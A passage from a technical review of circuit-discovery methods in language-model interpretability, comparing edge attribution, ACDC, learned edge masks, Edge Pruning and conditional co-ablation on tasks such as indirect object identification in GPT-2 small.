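| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | not run |

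Exact patching is slightly ahead on GPT-2 small, but EAP-IG and GIM both beat it in the two Qwen columns. If single-edge effects were the best basis for choosing a circuit, an approximation could not do better than the exact scores. These results support the idea that EAP-IG and GIM benefit from spreading credit for joint effects.

But a high CPR doesn't necessarily mean a faithful circuit. A ranking whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score 1, so an average of 2.13 means many circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. This can happen because CPR ranks edges by signed score, which leaves edges that work against the answer, such as those from negative name movers, until last. On CMD, which penalizes overshooting and ranks edges by absolute score, GIM is only about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR may come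 from separating helpful edges from harmful ones.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) takes this further with a method that learns its scores by training. It reports first place on the official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average of 5.6. The leaderboard uses a secret test set, so this average isn't strictly comparable with the numbers in the table. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared the component-level version with its own interaction-aware method on 12 model–task pairs, and found that the higher CPR of *Matryoshka attribution* came mostly from overshooting. On 1 − CMD, where a perfect circuit scores 1, *Matryoshka attribution* averaged about 0.08 and the interaction-aware method 0.76.

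Relevance patching coefficients can also replace gradients in this framework. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) did this in MIB's versions of EAP and EAP-IG on Llama 3.1, and reports good CMD results for edges between whole heads and MLPs.

But methods that both do well can select very different circuits. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and relevance patching to the same examples in five models, and the two sets of component scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. The average was 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

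## Scoring edges while the circuit is being built

EAP and related methods score every edge first and choose the circuit afterwards. Their scores come from the intact model and may no longer apply once a faithfulness test has corrupted thousands of other edges. Other methods measure edges while removing them, so each measurement reflects the removals so far. Ideally, a method would test each edge with all the others set as they will be in the final circuit. Nobody knows that circuit in advance, so these methods approach it in steps.

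### ACDC's greedy search

The best-known example is ACDC, from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
2. Start with a circuit that contains every edge, and sort the components from the output back to the input.
3. Take the first component and choose one of its incoming edges. Run the clean prompts with corrupted values on that edge and on every edge removed so far.
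4. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and these. If it is less than a threshold τ above the current circuit's divergence, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

ACDC tests the first edge in the intact model, as ordinary noising does, but it tests the last few in nearly the final circuit. When it reaches an edge in the middle of the model, it has finished pruning the edges after the receiving component but has not started on those before it.

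ACDC deletes whichever input of an OR gate it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer transformer in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP computes the OR of their outputs as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). ACDC found one of the two heads, and a gradient-based ranking of heads found neither.

The softmax example, in which two upstream heads each add 4 to an attention score, works the same way. If the search allows each removal to lower the attention weight by up to 0.1, it removes the first head, which lowers the weight by 0.018. It then keeps the second, because removing it would lower the weight by another 0.48. EAP gives each head a score of 0.0013 and would probably discard both.

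The order of testing also matters in trained models. For a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested the heads within a layer in increasing order of index, although the index has no meaning. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* varied this order for IOI in GPT-2 small at a fixed threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

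Another weakness is that the threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. If τ is 0.002 and 1,000 removals each raise the divergence by 0.001, ACDC accepts all of them and ends up with a divergence of 1.

The choice of metric also affects the search. If ACDC tries to keep the logit difference high, it discards the negative name movers, because removing them raises the logit difference. In one run that instead tried to match the full model's logit difference, the circuit's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with a target of about 3.55. A component that raises the value looks harmful when the value is above the target and useful when it is below. KL divergence was more reliable. With a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in the hand-found IOI circuit. It recovered negative name movers only at a much lower threshold, where it kept 443 edges and included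 heads outside the hand-found circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

### Masks trained by gradient descent

ACDC makes one irreversible decision at a time. A *learned mask* instead gives every component or edge a coefficient between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). Gradient descent adjusts all the coefficients together, and the loss includes a penalty on the number kept.

The idea came to circuit discovery from *subnetwork probing*. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tested whether the language model BERT encodes properties such as parts of speech. They froze BERT's weights, multiplied them by masks, and trained the masks along with a small classifier.

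The masks have to end at 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs a function without jumps. Cao and colleagues solved this with random masks. Each mask has a trainable number θ. At every training step, they draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. They stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clip whatever falls outside 0 and 1. The mask is then often exactly 0 or exactly 1, and θ determines how often. The penalty uses the probability that the mask isn't zero, which changes smoothly with θ.

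Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to compare it with ACDC. They dropped the classifier, used the KL divergence from the full model as the loss, and used each mask to blend a component's clean and corrupted outputs. They then measured how well each method separated the edges in hand-found circuits from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and subnetwork probing 0.82. With the task's own metric, ACDC fell to 0.59 and subnetwork probing to 0.71, so neither method was consistently better.

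### Masks on edges

Subnetwork probing removes whole components. To mask edges instead, give the edge from *u* to *v* a coefficient m_uv and compute the input of *v* as

x_v = Σ [m_uv z_u + (1 − m_uv) z′_u], over every earlier component *u*

Here z_u is the sender's output in the current masked run and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to one mask is

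∂L/∂m_uv = (z_u − z′_u) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss at the input of *v*. EAP uses the same kind of product, but it takes both z_u and the gradient from the clean run. Here they come from a run in which every other edge already has its current mask. As the masks move towards the final circuit, so do the conditions under which the method measures each edge.

In *Gradient Descent Over Interpolated Activation Patches for Circuit Discovery*, an undated project note, Glen Taggart says the main advantage of the approach is that the gradients are "(closer to) in the context of the learned circuit", which matters when the components' effects depend on each other nonlinearly.

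The note covers the 9,504 edges between pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, along with connections from the corrupted input to the heads and from the heads to the output. Each edge has a trainable coefficient θ, and the algorithm is:

1. Run the model normally and save the clean output of every head.
2. Go through the heads from the first layer to the last. For each one, build an input in which every earlier head contributes (1 − θ) times its saved clean output plus θ times its newly computed, patched output. Compute this head's own patched output from that input.
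3. Run the model to the end with the patched outputs and calculate the loss.
4. Update all the coefficients by gradient descent and repeat.

Every receiving head gets a different mixture, so the simplest implementation would need a separate run for each head or even each edge. Taggart processes the heads of a layer in parallel, so each update needs roughly one run per layer. An update still took 10 to 30 seconds and used about 15 GB of GPU memory with eight prompts at a time.

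In a sample result for IOI, three of the four S-inhibition heads feed all three name movers, as they should. The result includes 17 of the 26 heads in the known circuit and 12 others. Taggart had done little tuning and judged the performance "not competitive", adding that nonlinear dependencies seemed to cause problems for this method as well.

### What a mask does at an OR gate and an AND gate

A toy loss shows how such problems can arise. Let a and b be the masks on a gate's two inputs, and let p be the penalty for keeping an edge. The loss is the output lost plus the penalty:

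OR: (1 − a)(1 − b) + p(a + b)

AND: 1 − ab + p(a + b)

| Edges kept | OR loss | AND loss |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2p | 2p |
| one | p | 1 + p |
| neither | 1 | 1 |

For any p between 0 and 1, the OR loss is lowest when exactly one edge is kept. The slope of this loss with respect to a is p − (1 − b). In the intact model b is 1, so the slope is p, and the gate's output contributes nothing to it, as with EAP. But the penalty lowers both masks, and once b falls below 1 − p, the slope for a becomes negative and a starts to rise.

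With p = 0.2 and starting values of a = 0.95 and b = 0.90, both masks fall at first. Mask b drops below 0.8 while a is still at about 0.91, after which a climbs to 1 and b falls to 0. If we swap the starting values, the method keeps b instead. The difference between the masks grows exponentially until one reaches a limit, so a tiny difference at the start, or a little noise in training, determines which edge stays in the circuit.

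For AND, keeping both edges is best if p is below one half. The slope of the loss with respect to a is p − b, so gradient descent raises a only if b is greater than p. If p = 0.1 and both masks start at 0.05, both slopes are positive and both masks fall to 0. The loss then stays at 1, although keeping both edges would reduce it to 0.2. The masks stay at 0 because gradient descent follows only the local slope, and restoring one edge without the other does not reduce the loss.

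Starting near the full model avoids this problem, and ACDC does so by design. Cao and colleagues set the penalty to zero for the first quarter of training and raised it gradually over the next half, which also gives jointly necessary parts a chance to remain in the circuit.

If p is between 0.5 and 1, the best solution under the toy loss keeps one edge of the OR gate but drops the AND gate entirely, because the AND gate needs two edges to produce the same output. A search for very small circuits may therefore lose mechanisms that need several edges together before it loses mechanisms with redundant edges.

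### Edge Pruning

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) developed edge masks into a practical method. The method uses the masked sum above, random masks like those of Cao and colleagues, and the KL divergence from the full model as its loss.

With edge masks, each component needs its own version of the residual stream, so Edge Pruning stores all earlier outputs separately and sums them again for each component. This takes more memory than ordinary pruning.

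The penalty also replaces the fixed p with a target for the share of edges to remove, which rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. If s is the current share and t the target, the method adds λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)² to the loss and adjusts the two λ values during training to keep s close to t. The researchers had trouble removing enough edges with edge masks alone, so they gave each component its own mask, which can switch off all its outgoing edges at once. At the end, they rounded every mask to 0 or 1.

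They compared the method with ACDC and EAP on 30 different wordings of the IOI task. All three methods removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges and ran on the same type of GPU:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

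A model that chose randomly between the two names would have a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than chance. Edge Pruning also produced a circuit as faithful as one of ACDC's, using less than half as many edges. Edge Pruning's running time barely grows with the size of the dataset because the number of training steps is fixed.

On simpler tasks, the advantage mostly disappeared. When the IOI prompts all used one wording, or when the model only had to choose between "he" and "she", the methods found about equally faithful circuits at larger sizes. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time, or with a linear approximation, is good enough for such tasks.

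They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False", either after an instruction or after three worked examples. The circuit for the instruction prompt had 1,041 edges and got 79.25% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for the worked-examples prompt had 1,464 edges and got 87.25% right, compared with 89.25%. Both circuits used less than 0.04% of the model's edges. Each gave the same answer as the full model about 90% of the time, although its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the full model's. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

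As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, learned masks don't depend on the order of testing, but they do depend on the penalty, the learning rate and their starting values.

### Adding attribution and learned search

Using EAP to discard most edges first can save time. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) runs EAP with a very low cut-off, uses its scores to set the masks' starting values, and then runs Edge Pruning on the remaining edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone, and the circuit was about equally faithful (a KL divergence of 0.188 compared with 0.190).

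The hybrid circuit contained all four S-inhibition heads, while a small EAP circuit missed some. Gu and colleagues say EAP undervalues these heads because they work together with others. That explanation is doubtful because noising gives full credit to each component when several are jointly necessary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that one of these heads, 8.6, had the highest noising score. The error may instead come from the gradient estimate or the choice of corrupted prompts.

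The filter is also risky because Edge Pruning can't restore an edge that EAP has discarded. A low cut-off keeps redundant edges with small scores but not those with scores of zero. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model, and didn't tune the cut-off.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) goes back to masking components, but at several scales at once, from whole blocks down to single neurons.

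All these searches start again for every new task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train one policy that removes edges for many tasks. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest for a task. At each step, it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. The model then runs once with the remaining circuit, and the reward depends on how many edges are gone and whether faithfulness is still above a target.

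The policy picks the edges to remove in each batch one at a time and re-scores the rest after each pick, so that it can learn not to remove two edges that matter only together. But the model doesn't run between picks, so the policy has to predict such dependencies from features like an edge's attribution score and the layers it connects. It gets feedback only from the result of the whole batch.

Khadka trained the policy on 12 variants of the IOI, greater-than and code documentation tasks, then applied it to seven other tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept would be left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG ranking. Removing these edges made the circuit less faithful on nine of the ten tasks examined, so the policy corrects some of the ranking's mistakes.

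However, running ACDC separately on each task found a smaller circuit than the policy did on nine of the ten tasks. For a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on IOI, ACDC needed 211 edges and the policy kept 1,123, although the policy's circuit was somewhat more faithful. On the tenth task, naming a country's capital, ACDC's faithfulness never exceeded 0.72 at the three thresholds tried, while the policy reached 0.89. The policy used about 2,500 model runs per task, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but training the policy took another 600,000 runs, and adapting it to each new task took about 40,000 more.

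Tan and colleagues also train one system for many tasks, but theirs predicts the whole circuit without removing anything. They start from the Hessian formula for two edges into the same input, which implies that an edge's score should depend on its neighbours. They use a graph neural network, in which each element repeatedly updates its description using the descriptions of those connected to it, a step called *message passing*. Here the elements are the model's edges, described by activations on both prompts and gradients from the clean run. They train the network on models whose correct circuits are known.

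On 16 model–task pairs held back from training, the median AUROC was 0.946. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Without message passing, the median was 0.926. The small gain fits the idea that information about neighbouring edges helps, but Tan and colleagues note that interactions may not be the reason. An existing method they adapted, which trains masks separately for each pair, reached 0.950.

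The models are semi-synthetic. Researchers start from a transformer compiled with Tracr and train a new one to carry out the same computation with more natural weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interactions in the compiled transformers they examined. If the retrained versions also have few, there is little to gain from modelling interactions on this benchmark.

### A working circuit and the paths it leaves out

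Measuring edges in the context of the circuit solves half of the redundancy problem. The circuit works because it keeps one input to each OR gate, but without the denoising term that Chen and colleagues added, nothing in the search favours including the other input.

Bhaskar and colleagues saw signs of the missing paths. They removed single edges from four of their circuits and the same edges from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered only to the circuit. We would expect this if an edge was redundant in the model and the search had already deleted its partner. They also ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points. The resulting circuits were about equally faithful, but on IOI the Jaccard index between two of them was typically only 0.5 to 0.65.

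How much the circuits differ depends on what the search has to preserve. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that when Edge Pruning had to match the model's full predictions on IOI, the least similar pair of circuits had a similarity index of 0.34. When Edge Pruning only had to get the name right, the lowest index fell to 0.06.

The same study then searched for different circuits by penalising the reuse of edges from an earlier one. For IOI, it found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 in common. Each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The study concludes that both mechanisms are active when the model runs normally.

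Its own results make this doubtful. If the circuits were independent alternatives, like the inputs of an OR gate, the model should still work without one of them. But removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or each circuit may work only when the rest of the model is inactive.

A mask search can also assemble a computation that the model doesn't normally perform. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of a trained model, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences. Subnetwork probing could still find masks that brought the shuffled model's predictions closer to the original's, especially with zero ablation.

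A circuit with only three edges in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* may be another example. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time when everything else is set to zero. The edges run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the intact model. But with nothing arriving at its queries and keys, it should attend equally to every token. John appears twice in the prompt and Mary once, so a head that lowers the score of each name it attends to would lower John's more. That would give the right answer without any of the duplicate-token, induction or S-inhibition heads.

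These three edges also interact strongly in the full model. Removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. If the rest of the model stayed in place, a greedy search would delete whichever of the three it tested first and keep the other two.

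## Finding components that matter only after others are removed

A search that stops once it has a working circuit can miss the components that would take over if that circuit were removed. To find them, a researcher can remove the circuit and look for components that become more important. Wang and colleagues did this by hand when they found the backup name movers. Gong and colleagues turn it into a general ranking method called *conditional co-ablation*, or CoAx.

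### Two effects for each candidate

The researcher first chooses a *primary set*, such as the three name movers. CoAx then scores every other head:

1. Run the intact model and save the logits at the last position.
2. Remove the candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Run the model without the primary set and save the new logits.
4. Remove the candidate as well, and record how the logits change from step 3.
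5. Measure the size of both changes and subtract the first from the second.

The heads whose effect grows most come first. To measure size, let vᵢ be the fall in the logit of token i and pᵢ the probability that the intact model gives that token. The size of the change is

Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting most. If every logit falls by the same amount, the size is zero, as it should be, because the prediction stays the same. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and one other token 0.4, and removing a head lowers only Mary's logit by 1, the size is 0.24. For small changes, the size is about twice the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The measure doesn't use the right answer, so it also registers effects on tokens other than the two names.

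CoAx needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates. With 48 prompts on one GPU, it took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

### What the second run adds

Gong and colleagues prove that a score from the intact model can miss a backup completely. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b be the activation of a backup, normally 1. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, which is an OR gate. In the intact model q is 1, so changing b has no effect on the output and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of a head with the same activation but no connection to the output. When the primary set is removed, the output equals b.

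The proof applies to scores based on one component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. It does not rule out finding this backup with other evidence, such as which heads tend to be active together. Gradients averaged along a path, as in EAP-IG, can also detect the backup if the path weakens it together with the primary set.

The second result is that the growth equals the sum of all interactions that link the candidate to one or more members of the primary set. By the Möbius expansion, the joint drop from removing the primary set and the candidate is the sum of the interaction terms for every subset of them. Subtracting the drop from removing the primary set alone leaves the terms that include the candidate. Subtracting the candidate's own drop in the intact model then leaves only its interactions with the primary set. With three name movers, there are seven such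 terms: three pairs, three triples and one term for all four heads.

This sum is exact for the logits, but CoAx doesn't give the separate terms, which can cancel each other out. The terms beyond pairs added little on IOI, where a ranking that used only pairwise interactions did almost as well as CoAx, though it took twice as many runs.

### Recovering the IOI backups

The main test was to rank the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that aren't name movers. The table gives each ranking's AUC, here the chance that one of the eight documented backups ranks above another head:

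| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching on the intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the attribution patching score | 0.911 |
| Growth in effect, pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| Growth in the AtP* score | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |
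| Effect after removal divided by effect before | 0.984 |

Many unrelated heads have large effects both before and after the removal, so measuring effects only afterwards isn't enough. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two measurements. Gradients work nearly as well as real ablations if we compute them both before and after the removal. This is useful for edges because running EAP again without the known components would only double the computation. Gong and colleagues tested heads, so we don't know how well this would work for edges.

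The result looks cleaner by AUC than in a short list of candidates. CoAx's top eight heads include only four of the eight documented backups, and its top 20 include about six. This may be partly because CoAx squares the effects. A head whose effect rises from 1 to 1.2 gains 0.44, while a dormant head whose effect rises from 0 to 0.5 gains only 0.25. Dividing the second effect by the first avoids this and puts all eight backups in the top 20, but the ratio is unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

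Gong and colleagues also checked that the ranking depends on which heads they remove. They chose 16 of 5,000 random sets of three heads that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and size of output change. The AUC averaged about 0.40, worse than chance, when these were the primary sets, and was 0.69 when the S-inhibition heads were.

The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five are documented backups. CoAx had an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

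### Whether these heads carry the repair

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. The backups therefore account for only about half of the heads' direct compensation. Weaker suppression by the negative name movers probably accounts for some of the rest.

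To test whether the response of a group of heads matters, the researchers removed the name movers and fixed the group's outputs at their values in the intact model. Fixing the documented backups this way lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. The further drop was 0.27 for random heads, 0.90 for CoAx's top eight, and 1.36 for AtP*'s top eight, which include no documented backups. So a large drop means that a group's response helps the model, but it isn't enough to identify the group as the missing backups.

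The response was also gradual. As the researchers weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average loss from removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This increase is almost linear, consistent with the linear responses that Ahmad and colleagues found.

Adding CoAx's top eight heads also made the circuit more complete. The researchers removed the name movers from both the model and a circuit, and compared the two drops in logit difference. The gap between the drops was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit, and 0.24 with CoAx's heads instead of the documented backups. The gap fell further, to 0.18, with the eight heads that had the largest effects after removal. Only one of these is a documented backup, so a circuit can have a small gap even if it lacks most of the documented backups.

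A stricter test removed the name movers together with CoAx's eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced CoAx's. That isn't a close match, since the documented removal lowers the logit difference by only 1.30. CoAx did better on the full prediction, with a KL divergence of 0.17 from the documented removal, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

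### Other behaviours and models

The evidence is weaker where nobody has documented the backups. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests, pairing each of four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads) with three kinds of prompt. They measured how much each remaining head repaired by holding it at its intact output, and compared this with its CoAx rank on other prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.123. The average was 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

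Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences. They removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more chosen by CoAx. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four and ten random heads. It did 6.7 times as much on average, but choosing the ten with AtP* on the intact model did 6.9 times as much. CoAx beat AtP* in five of the eight models, so the test doesn't show a clear benefit from conditioning on a removal. The test also ranks methods by damage, a criterion they reject on IOI because removing heads unlike the documented backups can do more damage.

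### Supplying the primary set

Before running CoAx, someone has to choose which components to remove. On IOI, CoAx still worked well when this choice was incomplete, with an AUC of 0.94 from just one name mover. Including unrelated heads made it less accurate, and adding four of them to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

CoAx can still miss redundant components if the primary set is incomplete. If any one of three components is enough to produce the behaviour, CoAx finds the third only if the primary set contains the other two. A researcher can add likely backups to the set and search again, but every wrong addition makes the next ranking less reliable.

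If we don't know a circuit, we could try each head in turn as the primary set. This would require testing 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and 523,776 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it would still miss dependencies that involve three components.

### Three backups that barely interact

The IOI results seem to conflict with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that removing the name movers hardly changed the effects of backups 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10. CoAx's AUC of 0.941 means it must rank these three heads fairly high. Even if they caused the whole gap between that AUC and a perfect score of 1, they would rank above 84% of the non-backup heads on average.

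Gong and colleagues ablated by setting outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from a paired three-name prompt. This difference is probably not the main explanation, since CoAx's AUC was 0.974 with averages and 0.961 with values from other prompts. But those replacements came from IOI prompts, so the comparison doesn't rule it out.

The studies also measured different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used each head's total effect on the logit difference, while CoAx uses each head's total effect on the whole prediction. Gong and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of each backup's effect lies along the difference between the two names, so a head can rise in CoAx's ranking while its effect on the logit difference stays almost the same. When Gong and colleagues measured the logit difference, the average effect of removing one backup rose only from 0.046 to 0.102.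 Some backups' effects on the logit difference could easily show no growth, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Removing the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 doesn't change the output of head 9.0. Heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream, so 9.0 doesn't receive the output of 9.6 or 9.9, and 10.0 is in a later layer. The removal can therefore change 9.0's effect only through later components.

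Head 10.10 interacts with name mover 9.9 by +0.050. Its interaction with all three name movers together is −0.015, so the terms involving the other two must more than cancel the first. The backups may also compensate for one another. In Gong and colleagues' data, the interaction between the name movers and the backups as groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. The growth of the eight backups, measured separately, adds up to only about 0.45. The remaining 0.27 comes from interactions that involve at least two backups, which tests of one backup at a time can't detect.

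### Averaging over every context

Other methods consider each component in many contexts, so they don't need to choose a primary set. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is the average contribution a component makes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this to neurons and estimates the values with an adaptive algorithm, because there are too many combinations to test.

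The Shapley value divides each interaction in the Möbius expansion equally among the components involved. A backup therefore gets credit even if it does nothing in the intact model. But the two inputs of an AND gate also get equal shares, so a component's Shapley value doesn't show whether it is a backup or a necessary part.

Aghilar and colleagues keep more of this information. For each head, they compute how much switching it on improves the result in every context, where a context is a choice of which other heads are on. They then define three quantities:

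- unique: the smallest gain in any context;
- redundant: the gain with every other head off, minus the smallest gain;
- synergistic: the largest gain, minus the gain with every other head off.

The table applies these methods to one input of each toy gate. The last column shows how much the size of that input's effect grows after removing the other input, which is what CoAx measures.

| Gate | Shapley value | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Growth |
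|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The three-part split distinguishes AND from OR, even with three inputs, where the sign of the interaction fails to do so. CoAx's growth also distinguishes them, but it misses XOR because removing one XOR input changes the other from harmful to helpful without changing the size of its effect. Backup head 11.2 behaves somewhat like an XOR input, since it helps the answer instead of hurting it once the name movers are removed, but its effect on the logit difference also shrinks in magnitude.

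Aghilar and colleagues tested ten IOI heads and found that duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 were redundant and showed no synergy. This makes sense because both signal to the S-inhibition heads that a name has appeared before. Name mover 9.6 had a redundant part of 1.37 and a unique part of −1.21. Aghilar and colleagues read the negative value as consistent with backup behaviour, but the unique part is a head's smallest gain in any context, which would be zero for an ordinary backup. A value of −1.21 means that the head does considerable harm in at least one context, as an XOR input does.

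None of the ten heads was a documented backup, so this experiment doesn't test whether the method finds dormant backups. The split also relies on extremes, so it doesn't show how often a head behaves that way. It requires testing every combination of heads, or a sample that may miss the most extreme combinations.

### Heads that are active together

Correlations in the heads' activity can suggest groups of heads without any ablation. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a method that records the size of each head's output at every token, then estimates how much information each pair of heads carries redundantly and how much it carries only in combination. The method uses pairs because a decomposition over all the heads is intractable.

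*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that ablating the most synergistic heads first changes a model's predictions more than ablating heads in random order. It argues that removing redundant elements should have little effect because redundancy makes a system robust. But this holds only while a copy of the removed element remains. Heads that carry redundant information also may not be able to replace each other's effect on the output.

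Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, uses joint activity only to propose groups of heads, then tests the groups by ablation. For each of 2,000 examples, Xu records whether each head's strongest attention weight is above or below its median. Xu then clusters heads that tend to be high or low together after accounting for all the other heads. To test a cluster, Xu sets its heads' outputs to zero and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

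Clusters from two ordinary transformers passed this test on both kinds of text tried, though one result was weak. In OLMo 1B, removing a cluster of ten heads lowered next-token accuracy on natural text from 28% to 10%, while removing random groups slightly lowered the loss. But in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its subnetworks, removing a cluster of 22 heads also lowered the loss. This cluster had passed a statistical check for real structure, so judging it by its heads' joint activity alone would have been misleading.

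The choice of metric matters here too. In Pythia 1B, removing a cluster of nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. The loss compares the correct token's logit with all the others, so the competing logits must have fallen by about 2.95 overall. Most of the fall was therefore a general shift with little effect on the prediction. This is a simpler explanation than Xu's suggestion that later parts of the model made up for the missing heads. The cluster still mattered somewhat, since accuracy fell from 28% to 21%.

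Joint activity also found the IOI backups surprisingly well. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output sizes tracked those of the name movers, the AUC was 0.93, almost as high as CoAx's. This was partly because joint activity favours late layers, where all the backups are. Among heads in layers 9 to 11, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.91 for CoAx. Joint activity did worse than random selection at choosing eight heads whose removal, along with the name movers, reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups. The average gap in logit difference was 1.79 for its top eight heads and 1.24 for eight random heads.
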